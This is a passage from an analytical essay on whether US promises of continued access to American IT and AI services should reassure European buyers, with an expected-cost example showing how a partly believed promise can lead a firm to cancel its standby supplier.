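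### Does self-interest make a promise unnecessary?

Reiners thinks Europeans overrate the danger, because a cutoff would hurt the United States too. Spending figures support this for a general cutoff. The EU spends 264 billion euros a year on American proprietary IT, so if a scare moved 2 percent of that spending to non-American suppliers, American companies would lose more than 5 billion euros a year.

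Self-interest protects a single customer much less. Losing the International Criminal Court as a customer would have cost its American evidence-software vendor about half a million dollars a year. The June order hurt Americans partly because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. This restraint will weaken as providers learn to check nationality and ownership, because the government will be able to cut off foreigners without annoying voters at home. Reiners, too, thinks Washington should guarantee access to reassure Europeans.

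Chavez expects that breaking the public "ironclad" commitment without a compelling reason would itself harm the United States, because other buyers would notice. That harm is real but hard to estimate, and a president who thinks a model is dangerous may gladly accept it.

A promise that customers only partly believe can also leave them worse off. Suppose the parcel company from the earlier example faces an 8 percent yearly risk of a cutoff that would cost it 6 million euros. A standby costing 250,000 euros a year would reduce that loss to 600,000 euros. The company buys the standby because its expected yearly cost is 298,000 euros with it and 480,000 without it. Washington then promises continued access, and the company lowers its estimate of the risk to 3 percent. Its expected yearly cost is now 268,000 euros with the standby and 180,000 without it, so it cancels the standby, expecting to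 save 88,000 euros a year.

If the company cancels and the promise is worthless, leaving the risk at 8 percent, it will be 182,000 euros a year worse off. It should cancel only if it is more than about two thirds sure that the promise is good. Cancelling also raises the largest loss anyone can threaten it with from 600,000 euros back to 6 million. A government that made such promises widely would therefore gain leverage over its customers and have more reason to break its word.
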